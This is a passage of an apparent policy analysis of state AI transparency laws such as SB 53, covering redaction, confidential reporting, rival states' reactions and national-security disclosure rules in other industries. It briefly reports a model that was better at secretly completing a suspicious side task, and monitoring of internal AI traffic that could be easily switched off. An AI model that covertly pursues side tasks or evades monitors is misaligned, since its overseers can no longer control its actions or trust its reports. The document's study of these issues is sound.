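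The example also shows why a country may not want to calm its rival. Khrushchev could have reassured Washington only by admitting how weak he was. Honest disclosures by American AI companies, by contrast, usually show strength, so they can calm a rival only if it had imagined something more extreme. Anthropic's caveats about its fourfold productivity figure might calm a reader who had seen only the headline number.

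A rival also has to believe a disclosure before it will act on it, and companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps a little, though the Chinese government may doubt that California would enforce the ban for China's benefit. Outside assessments such as METR's are probably more convincing, if the rival considers the assessor independent.

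Even a credible account of the leader's capabilities may not reassure a rival, because the rival also worries about how the leader will use them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to show that it would not use the advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. The other state can't observe that intention directly. A safety framework describes how a company prevents accidents and misuse, and contains almost nothing about what the US government would do with a commanding lead.

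### Transparency that reassures can also expose

Arms control agreements depend on the same kind of reassurance, and they are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why two states keep arming when agreed limits would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. But inspectors may also see other things.

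In their model one state might arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. The required level of monitoring rises with the speed at which the other state could arm and with the advantage it would gain.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement.

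An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would deter cheating without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable to attack. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, such a level would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection is both thorough enough to prove compliance and safe for the inspected state. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never proved that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they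 might reveal weaknesses. In the same period, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's cooperation.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the thing to monitor is small, quick to make, hard to tell from civilian equipment and kept close to other secrets. A frontier model fits most of that description. Its weights are a file, the same chips serve customers and researchers, and evidence of how fast a laboratory is progressing is kept close to the methods behind that progress. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for this last reason.

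Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a narrower agreement. They accept that states probably can't control AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, so other states could check for such a project without learning much else. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Another problem is that satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training its owner's next model.

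The state transparency laws create some of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe, but without the restraint that a rival would promise in an agreement. A company that publishes under California's law reveals something to every foreign reader, and no foreign government promises anything in return. Proposals for mutual disclosure are meant to correct this. Until one succeeds, the exposure is small as long as companies publish only general methods.

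### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether a rival could try harder than it already does. If it couldn't, disclosure can't provoke it and Kokotajlo is right. Officials could look for signs of spare capacity, such as chips that sit idle or do less important work. They would also need to know what the rival believed beforehand, since the same report can alarm a government that thought it was level and calm one that feared it was years behind. American intelligence agencies may have some idea of this, but state legislators and AI companies mostly don't.

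The size of the gap also matters, but its effect depends on what the rival thinks losing would mean. In the formal models, a rival that is far behind relaxes because it can't win. That is plausible if AI changes military power gradually, as electricity did, so that a country a year or two behind can still defend itself. Katzke and Futerman examine the opposite assumption, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would see the leader's success as a threat to its survival, and learning that it was 18 months behind would make it more desperate.

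The rival would also have choices that the race models leave out. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could steal the leader's research and keep up or, if the leader's security were too good for that, strike its data centres with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. In their view, better secrecy wouldn't remove the danger to the leader, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence but would build it if it expected the other to.

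In a trust dilemma, what a disclosure reveals matters more than how much it reveals. Evidence that a leading laboratory has slowed down or accepted outside limits would give a rival a reason to hold back. Evidence that the laboratory's models are speeding up their own development would give the rival a reason to race or attack. Most of the figures American companies have published so far are of the second kind.

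## How redactions and confidential reports protect information, and where they fail

The state laws limit what rivals can read in two ways. Developers may black out passages in the documents they publish, and their reports to state offices about internal models are confidential. Developers decide for themselves what to redact, and no official routinely checks those decisions. The confidential reports are exposed if state computer systems are breached, and Chinese hackers have broken into the systems of several state governments.

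### What a developer may cut

SB 53's redaction clause, section 22757.12(f), covers the documents that the law makes a developer publish, which are the framework, the transparency report and the reasons for any change to the framework. A developer may cut whatever is necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its own cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
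- to comply with a federal or state law

The published version must describe the kind of information redacted and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows. If the explanation would itself endanger national security, the developer can leave it out too. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53's redaction clause doesn't cover the internal-use summary, because the company never publishes it. The company therefore has no right under the law to redact the summary on national-security grounds, but it hardly needs one, since it writes the summary itself and the law sets no minimum content.

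New York and Illinois copied California's five purposes, duty to explain and five-year rule almost word for word. The three states differ in who else can see the full text and in what officials may do with confidential reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the company has a right to the full text of a published document | Nobody | Nobody yet, though the state office may consider making companies send in their frameworks | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
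| Which officials may read internal-use summaries | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | Those with a "specific need to know" |
| Where officials may send incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Any government body, which may also receive internal-use summaries | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
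| Whether they must weigh national security first | Yes, they must "strongly consider" it | No, they may consider it | Yes, they must "strongly consider" it |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### Whether anyone checks the cuts

No official in the three states has a duty to compare a published document with its full text. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared draft bills in four states and found that only California's gave the attorney general no right to ask for the unredacted version. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks later without that right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also lacks the yearly outside audits that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required.

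New York's original bill would have required companies to give officials unredacted copies on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The final law dropped that requirement. The original bill would also have made companies keep the full text for as long as a model was in use plus five years, but the final law requires only five years.

Illinois gives the auditor the full text, but the agency and the Attorney General receive the audit report with the company's redactions, even when they request it. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, although the act doesn't require companies to provide one.

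California's Attorney General could still obtain the full text indirectly. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a fine. The Attorney General could argue that a document doesn't comply because it is too heavily redacted, then use an investigation or lawsuit to demand the original, which the developer must keep for five years. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect a particular redaction without knowing what it hid. An employee could provide one, since SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General.

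### Who decides what national security requires

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact on national security grounds. The law doesn't define national security or require the developer to consult a federal agency. Companies know their own technology well, but they usually don't know what a foreign intelligence service has already collected, so they can't easily tell whether a redaction protects anything. The EU's code is stricter on this point, because a company can remove material from its model report on security grounds only where a binding law requires it.

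The clause also says a developer "may" redact, so it does not require companies to withhold anything. This matters most for estimates of how capable a company's internal models are and how fast it is progressing, because companies have commercial reasons to publish them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that the company doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One test asked models to diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

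This disclosure gives a rival government a very direct measure of how far there is left to go, and Anthropic could probably have justified redacting it. The company also described how much of its internal AI traffic its monitors read, and acknowledged that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. The cybersecurity ground for redaction seems to fit such details well, but Anthropic published them.

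### Whether the federal government could force a cut

Federal law can override the developer's choice of what to publish. If a federal rule barred a company from publishing something, the fifth ground for redaction in SB 53 would let the company remove it without breaking state law. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

It is hard to say which existing rule would stop a developer from describing a controlled technology in its framework. American export controls normally wouldn't, because they generally don't apply to unclassified information that a company publishes. The government would need a secrecy order, a new regulation or some other measure that restricts publication itself, and the company could challenge it in court as a restraint on speech.

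Where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a federal agency's contract with a developer, the contract takes precedence. If a Defense Department contract barred a developer from describing how a model performed on military tasks, the developer could leave those results out of a transparency report. The word "strictly" suggests that a general confidentiality term wouldn't be enough if the developer could satisfy both the contract and the law. But nobody outside would know the contract's terms, so it would be hard to check whether a claimed conflict was real. The New York and Illinois acts have no matching clause, though a developer could argue that federal law protects the contract there too.

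All three states also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer doesn't have to assess the danger of an agency lawfully using its model to plan cyberattacks, so it has no such assessment to publish or redact. The exclusion covers only the government's activity, so the developer still has to assess the risks of using the same model in its own research.

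### One paragraph from draft to publication

Suppose an invented company adds a threshold to its framework in July. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and an engineer drafts this one:

> We are adding a threshold for models that can automate AI research. An internal model that finished training in May solved 61 of our 100 research tasks, compared with 34 for our best product. Most of the gain came from a new way of generating practice problems. Two staff members must now approve each training run that the model starts.

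The company's lawyers can't cut the first sentence, because it states the change that the law requires them to publish. They can cut the third as a trade secret. The scores in the second could count as a trade secret too, since Hattingh points out that the mere fact of having achieved a capability may qualify, but the lawyers choose national security. They decide that the public should know about the approval rule and keep most of the last sentence. The company publishes this:

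> We are adding a threshold for models that can automate AI research. [Redacted: national security.] [Redacted: trade secret.] Two staff members must now approve each training run that [redacted: national security].

The redaction hides the method, the scores and the date, but a foreign analyst can still see that in July the company began to worry about automated research, for a reason it considers a matter of national security, and that something other than its staff has been starting training runs. The most likely explanation is a strong internal model, so the redaction only partly hides the estimate.

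Redacting a score may also do more harm than publishing it. Some rivals would find a score of 61 out of 100 reassuring, since the model still fails more than a third of the tasks. If a national-security label replaces the score, an anxious government might assume it is 95. Race models in the literature suggest that a rival that overestimates the leader may skip safety precautions it would otherwise have taken.

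The company could avoid leaving a visible gap by writing that it has added the threshold "in light of recent progress in AI". SB 53 requires a justification but doesn't say how specific it must be, and the ban on misleading statements probably wouldn't catch a sentence that is vague but true. The analyst would learn less, but so would everyone else. Readers wouldn't know anything was missing, and the company wouldn't have to explain the omission or keep a fuller version. The duties attached to redaction therefore give companies a reason to leave information out instead of redacting it.

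Gaps in real documents can give similar hints. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an item that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of model weights. A reader might guess that the redacted appendix also concerns security, but the guess is weak because the sections just before and after this group are about models. Anthropic could have hidden the gap by deleting the line and renumbering the rest.

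### How companies have used redactions

The best-documented redactions are in reports that companies published voluntarily and showed in full to METR. Companies probably redact better when an outsider can see what they removed, as METR could here, than they do otherwise.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it redacted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. SB 53 doesn't require companies to weigh commercial sensitivity against public benefit, so in this respect Anthropic held itself to a higher standard than the law does. Anthropic also made the full text broadly available to its technical employees, which made it easier for them to object to a redaction,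 but a foreign agent on the technical staff could have read everything withheld from the public.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redactions in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, one as protecting public safety, and none as protecting national security. METR thought the labels were mostly right, but that one of the four intellectual-property passages was only commercially sensitive and that the public-safety passage also concerned the company's operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

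METR (2025) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's pilot report the previous October, finding the redactions justified on balance. Some material was also removed from METR's own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts, which included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that they hadn't changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a pre-publication review was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

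Those findings are reassuring about text that a company wrote and then cut, but they don't cover information that never went into a draft. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private, and some of that was important. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published result. Until METR made this public in its review, foreign readers and legislators relying on Anthropic's own documents would have overestimated the model.

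Anthropic made a more questionable cut in its August 2026 risk report. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model criticized the company in its review for removing one incident entirely. The model ranked the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are safe, and wrote that the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out.

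A company's own AI model has a conflict of interest in reviewing the company, which the review acknowledged at the start. But the model had access to the missing material, which readers don't. Its suggestion is also hard to fault on security grounds, because a general account of how a model misbehaved would seldom help a rival build a model. In the same report, the company cut an incident that was relevant to safety but published benchmark scores that measured its lead. A redaction policy designed to keep information from rivals might have cut the scores and kept the incident.

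### Trade secrets

Hattingh's main objection is that the trade-secret ground can defeat the purpose of the laws even when companies use it honestly. Information counts as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and it is commercially valuable because it is secret. For an AI developer, that can include training data, research ideas, business strategy, knowledge of what doesn't work, and safety testing. If a company invented an efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from a one-line description, the company could lawfully remove the whole test from its framework. The public could not then judge whether the test was any good.

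The vague definition of a trade secret also encourages companies to claim too much. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then a company has every reason to assume that it is. ZwillGen does warn companies that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures, but it leaves the decision to their legal teams.

Hattingh also makes a constitutional argument for acting early. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise had ended. The test was whether the company had a reasonable expectation, backed by investment, that the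 information would stay secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists without an explicit promise, because the companies had long been allowed to keep them secret. If states now let AI companies redact every trade secret, the companies may later be able to argue that they invested on that basis, and a state that passes a stricter law could then have to compensate them.

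Hattingh proposes barring a company from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Companies would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge a redaction, hear the company's side and have it publish an improved version.

Both remedies would narrow the trade-secret ground for redaction and leave the national-security ground unchanged. A company whose trade-secret claim was rejected could relabel the passage as a national-security matter. Courts have long experience of judging whether a secret has commercial value, but a state attorney general has little basis for rejecting a claim that a test result would help China. The national-security ground could then become the easier one to abuse. The labels on Anthropic's five redactions suggest that companies have seldom needed it so far, because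 the trade-secret ground covers so much.

Reviewing the redactions would create a security risk. Companies currently keep the full texts. If the attorney general had to check every redaction, a single state office would hold the most sensitive passages from every company.

### The confidential channel

State offices already hold the internal-use summaries and incident reports. The California Legislature, which the state constitution required to give reasons for exempting these from public-records requests, cited public safety and incident response, not foreign competition. That may explain why the act tells the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" against unauthorized access but sets no technical standard, such as keeping the files on a network with no internet connection. An office might protect the files differently if it expected a foreign intelligence service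 to try to obtain them.

A different body will hold each state's file. New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience counts in its favour, though writing security rules for banks is different from defending its own network. The New York State Senate's text calls for "reasonable" precautions, while California and Illinois call for "necessary" ones.

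Officials in all three states can also pass incident reports to other government bodies, and New York's office can pass on the internal-use summaries too. New York law keeps its exemption from public-records requests in force when a report moves to another government body, but it can't change federal records law or the records laws of other states. A report sent to a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for classified and confidential commercial information. Publication is therefore unlikely, but the agency would have to apply those exemptions correctly.

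The yearly reports are a smaller risk. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise national security, so they make that judgement instead of the developer. California's report on incidents doesn't cover internal-use summaries, but New York's office can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which might include general findings from the summaries.

### Thefts from government offices

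Hackers and careless officials have exposed many confidential government files. These cases are close to what the AI laws create:

- **Secrets that companies filed with a regulator.** The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its filing system the year before. They stole companies' earnings announcements before publication, and the Commission later charged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from them.
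- **Companies' security plans.** In January 2024 hackers got into an online system where the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files but warned the plants that they might have.
- **Theft by a foreign state.** In 2015 the federal government's personnel office disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China.
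- **State networks.** The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that APT41, a hacking group it described as sponsored by the Chinese state, had compromised at least six American state governments in under a year.
- **The offices that would hold AI reports.** A ransomware gang broke into the Illinois Attorney General's office in 2021 and published files from it. In 2022 California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons.

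A small set of files that only a few people can see is easier to protect than a database that thousands use, and none of these offices was guarding such a small set. But the cases include every kind of institution in the chain, and one involves a group working for the rival that the AI debate is mostly about. It would be unwise to assume that the summaries are safe from a determined foreign intelligence service.

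A theft from a state office would matter less if the thief already had the information from the laboratory. The laboratory holds the full assessment, and the state has only a summary of it. The state's copies therefore add less risk when the laboratory is more likely to lose the information itself. Suppose, for illustration, that three state offices each have a 5% chance of losing their files in a given year, and that all breaches are independent. The chance that at least one office loses its files is then 14%. If the laboratory has a 20% chance of losing the same information, the three copies raise the total risk to 31%. If the laboratory's chance is 50%, they raise it to 57%.

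With six offices instead of three, the chance that at least one is breached rises to 26%, so the number of copies matters a good deal. This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but a flaw in widely used software could expose several offices at once. Losing three copies together is no worse than losing one, though, because a rival needs only one.

The Next Web reports that in spring 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get access to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, but a foreign intelligence service would have learned far more from two weeks of using the model than from any quarterly summary about it.

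Officials can limit the damage by controlling what the summaries contain. A thief would gain little from a finding that the risk from internal use is low, even with the main reasons, and much more from the benchmark scores and monitoring details behind it. But an official would need those scores and details to challenge the finding. A state office could avoid keeping a copy by inspecting the evidence at the company's premises. Illinois lets companies require their auditors to do this. SB 53 doesn't give California's office the right to inspect evidence there.

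### Lawsuits, auditors and whistleblowers

SB 53 shields the reports from public-records requests but doesn't mention subpoenas. In a lawsuit over a frontier model, the parties can demand each other's documents, which may include unredacted versions of documents the company has published. Judges can seal sensitive filings or restrict them to lawyers. But American courts generally presume that their records are open, so the company would have to persuade a judge that a secret deserved protection. A state attorney general who wanted to challenge a redaction would have to either prove the case in public or ask the court to hide the evidence from the public, which the law was meant to inform.

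The Illinois act lets a company bar its auditors from copying anything, so the company can avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen. But the act also requires the audit report to list everyone involved, and the company must publish that report with appropriate redactions. Unless the company redacts the names, a foreign intelligence service will have a list of outsiders who have recently read a laboratory's secrets. The act doesn't say which of the permitted grounds for redaction would cover names, though cybersecurity or national security might.

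SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation, but not to one who tells a journalist. The report is exempt from records requests, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the complaint would have to say something about what the employee reported. Large developers must also share anonymous internal reports with their officers and directors every quarter, which gives a few more people access to them.

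Lawsuits, audits and whistleblowers reveal redacted information more slowly and less reliably than hacking, and a foreign government can't count on any of them to produce a particular fact. They matter more to the domestic public, because they are the most likely way for anyone to discover that a company has redacted something it should have published.

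## National-security limits on safety disclosure in other industries

SB 53 lets each AI company decide which passages it must cut for national security. Older American laws on chemical plants' accident scenarios, nuclear technology, companies' reports to investors, and patents mostly give that decision to federal officials. Some of these laws guard against attackers who want details of a particular site, and others against foreign states that want to build the same technology. A limit that works against one danger may do little about the other.

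### Chemical plants' worst-case scenarios

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress later required American plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and to make the plans available to the public. About 15,000 plants had filed one by April 2000, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). For an accident such as the loss of everything in the plant's largest tank, each plan names the chemical and estimates how much would be released, how far it would spread and how many people live within that distance.

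The EPA considered putting chemical plants' risk management plans, including their accident scenarios, on the internet. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for a plant to attack without leaving a record. The EPA agreed to keep the scenarios offline, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release them in electronic form. In August 1999 the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* exempted the scenarios from that law for a year. During that year the government had to assess both the risk of posting them and the safety benefits of disclosure, then write permanent rules.

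The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause a chemical release. None had succeeded at an American plant, but in the previous two years police had twice caught domestic groups planning one. The department was most worried about the figures on how far a chemical would spread and whom it would reach, because an attacker could use them to compare plants and pick the one where a release would do the most harm. It was less worried about the chemical's name and the amount released, which give a rough idea of how to cause an accident. It was least worried about information on the plant's protective equipment, because an attacker was unlikely to use it or could easily find it elsewhere.

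The EPA assessed the benefits of publicity. Plants covered by the rules had reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The EPA's evidence that publicity prevents harm came from a different programme, which publishes data on factories' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production had risen 28%. The EPA acknowledged that other factors had contributed, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from publicity.

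The public can have a legal right to a document and still hardly ever read it. About 3,200 local committees held paper records on hazardous chemicals, and together they received only about 3,500 requests a year. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on an advocacy group's website, which ranked factories and explained the health effects of their emissions, than to request the committees' records.

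The final rule, described in the EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), provided for at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show photo identification may read the accident scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near their home or work. They may take handwritten notes but not copies, which somebody could scan and post online. The agencies put the less sensitive data on the internet, along with a system that tells people whether an accident might reach an address without revealing the scenario behind the answer.

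The 1999 law restricts officials and approved researchers, but not the plants. A company may publish its own scenarios, and officials may then publish them too. Officials who wilfully release the restricted pages face fines of up to $1 million a year, but they may give residents the same information in another form. Many local officials wouldn't obtain the scenarios because they feared the penalties, so the law kept information from people who were supposed to use it. States may also publish accident data that they collect under their own laws.

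Nobody can know how many attacks, if any, the reading rooms prevented. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA also took down the parts of the plans it had put online.

### Nuclear secrets and public licensing

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 out of fear that another country would build an atomic bomb. The act created a category of information called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in this category is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until officials decide to release it. Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

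Even before the act, the government had found it hard to publish some information about the bomb project safely while withholding the rest. In August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, a general account of the project without most of the engineering. A later edition omitted a sentence about a problem with the reactors that made plutonium. The Soviet translators restored it, which showed that they had compared the two editions.

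Officials also struggled to keep secret what outsiders could work out for themselves. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information from someone else, and the article appeared that November.

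Nuclear power needed different rules because in 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and gave people affected by a reactor the right to a hearing on its licence. They couldn't use that right without seeing the company's safety analysis. The government therefore declassified most reactor technology, and the safety analyses became public.

In 1980 Congress allowed one exception to disclosure, for "safeguards information", including detailed plans for guarding a plant and the location of equipment that a saboteur would need to reach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, may withhold such details if their release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. It must use the minimum restrictions necessary, and courts can review its decisions. People taking part in a licensing case can see the withheld material if they need it and pass a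 background check.

The Commission also decides what counts as a trade secret. A company that wants to keep part of an application private must explain why in a sworn statement. The Commission can publish the passage anyway if the public's need to understand the decision outweighs the harm to the company, a step that SB 53 lacks.

Official control doesn't guarantee that secrecy serves the public. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, updated its 1957 estimate of the damage that a severe reactor accident could cause. The new estimate was much worse, and the Commission didn't publish it. The papers became public only in 1973. The estimate would not have helped anyone build a bomb, but it could have hurt the industry that the Commission was trying to establish.

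### What companies may keep from investors

Companies that sell securities to the public have to describe their business and its risks, and foreign governments can read the filings. The main national-security exception is narrow. *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars companies from including classified information in documents for a securities offering. The company must first send the material to the relevant federal agency. If it leaves something out, it files a statement from the agency that the material is classified or that a decision is pending. Investors can therefore see that something is missing and that a government agency supports the omission.

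This exception would not cover most of what AI companies know about their own progress, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, for example, included figures on how much code Claude writes. Those figures came from the company's own engineering work, so Anthropic could not have relied on the exception to leave them out simply because a rival might find them useful.

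The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* required companies to keep accurate books but exempted those cooperating with a federal agency on national security. The exemption applies only if the head of the agency has issued a written directive, under presidential authority, that sets out the specific facts. A directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing, and each agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary of its directives.

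The closest parallel to AI incident reporting is a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. It gave companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding it was important to investors. Only the Attorney General could allow a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. The delay could last up to 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 60. The SEC had to approve any delay beyond that.

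The Department of Justice's (2023) guidelines allow a delay only when disclosing an attack would threaten national security; danger from the attack itself is not enough. The department expected that companies could usually describe an incident in general terms without creating a substantial risk. It listed a few exceptions, such as an attack through a software flaw that has no fix yet, or a disclosure that would warn criminals of a planned police operation. The department can also delay only part of a disclosure, for example how the attack worked but not when it happened.

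Companies have used the rule to delay disclosure, though apparently not often. A Justice Department official said in June 2024 that the department had allowed delays on several occasions, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on a securities-law blog. According to compliancehub.wiki, AT&T is the only company known to have publicly used the rule. In July 2024, it disclosed a theft of customers' call records that it had discovered in April.

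Business groups think the rule still forces companies to disclose too much too soon. In a letter summarized on freewritings.law, trade associations argue that the four-day deadline can alert attackers while an incident is still going on. They also say that companies' general descriptions of how they manage cyber risk have become boilerplate that tells investors little but still creates security risks. If AI companies' frameworks also become boilerplate, legislators would have reason to doubt that they are worth even a small risk. But these associations represent the companies that must make the disclosures, so they have an interest in weaker rules.

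### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent comes much closer to instructions for making something than any disclosure the AI transparency laws require. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) argues that the audience for patents has changed and that the world's filings now serve as an enormous intelligence database.

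The government can stop a patent from being published under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the process:

1. Staff at the Patent Office screen each application against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is secret. A version from 1971 included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.
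2. They send a possible match to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy.
3. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. The inventor can't get the patent or discuss the invention, and can face a fine or prison for doing so.
4. In peacetime the order lasts for a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times.
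5. The inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But the inventor may not know why the government imposed it, so there is little to argue against.

A Federal Register (2025) notice distinguishes orders that prevent illegal exports, orders that treat the application like other classified documents, and general orders for cases that fit neither description.

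Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The government imposed 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. Most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors. Of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024, 76 applied to private inventors, none of them in 2024.

In 2024, officials lifted fewer than 1% of the secrecy orders that had been in force at the start of the year, which suggests that they seldom reverse these decisions. Some of the inventions may still be dangerous, but outsiders can't check because, as the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out, the government hasn't released its current criteria. At least one invention clearly stayed secret longer than necessary. An inventor applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1936 and received it in 2000, when the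 technology was long obsolete. Yearly renewal is a weak check if the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to continue it.

Nestor sees two further problems with secrecy orders. Since 2013, patent law has given inventors more room to publish an invention before applying, and an order can't undo that publication. The orders may also violate the First Amendment, because they block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts have rarely considered this question, since few private inventors receive orders and those who do find it hard to bring a case. Inventors can claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real".

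### A saboteur or a competing state

| Law or rule | Main fear | Who decides what to withhold | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accident scenarios | A terrorist choosing a target | Federal officials, though a plant may publish its own | No fixed date; the President had to review the rules within six years |
| Restricted Data | A foreign state building nuclear weapons | Secret automatically; federal officials decide what to release | When officials declassify it |
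| Safeguards information | A thief or saboteur at a nuclear site | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, subject to the courts | No fixed date |
| Classified information in securities offerings | Harm to defence or foreign policy | The federal agency concerned | When the agency declassifies it |
| Delayed news of a cyberattack | Further attacks, or a warning to the attackers | Attorney General | After 30 days, with limited extensions |
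| Patent secrecy orders | A foreign adversary using the invention | The federal agency concerned | After a year, unless the agency renews it |
| SB 53 redactions | Any threat to national security, which the law doesn't define | The AI company | No fixed date |

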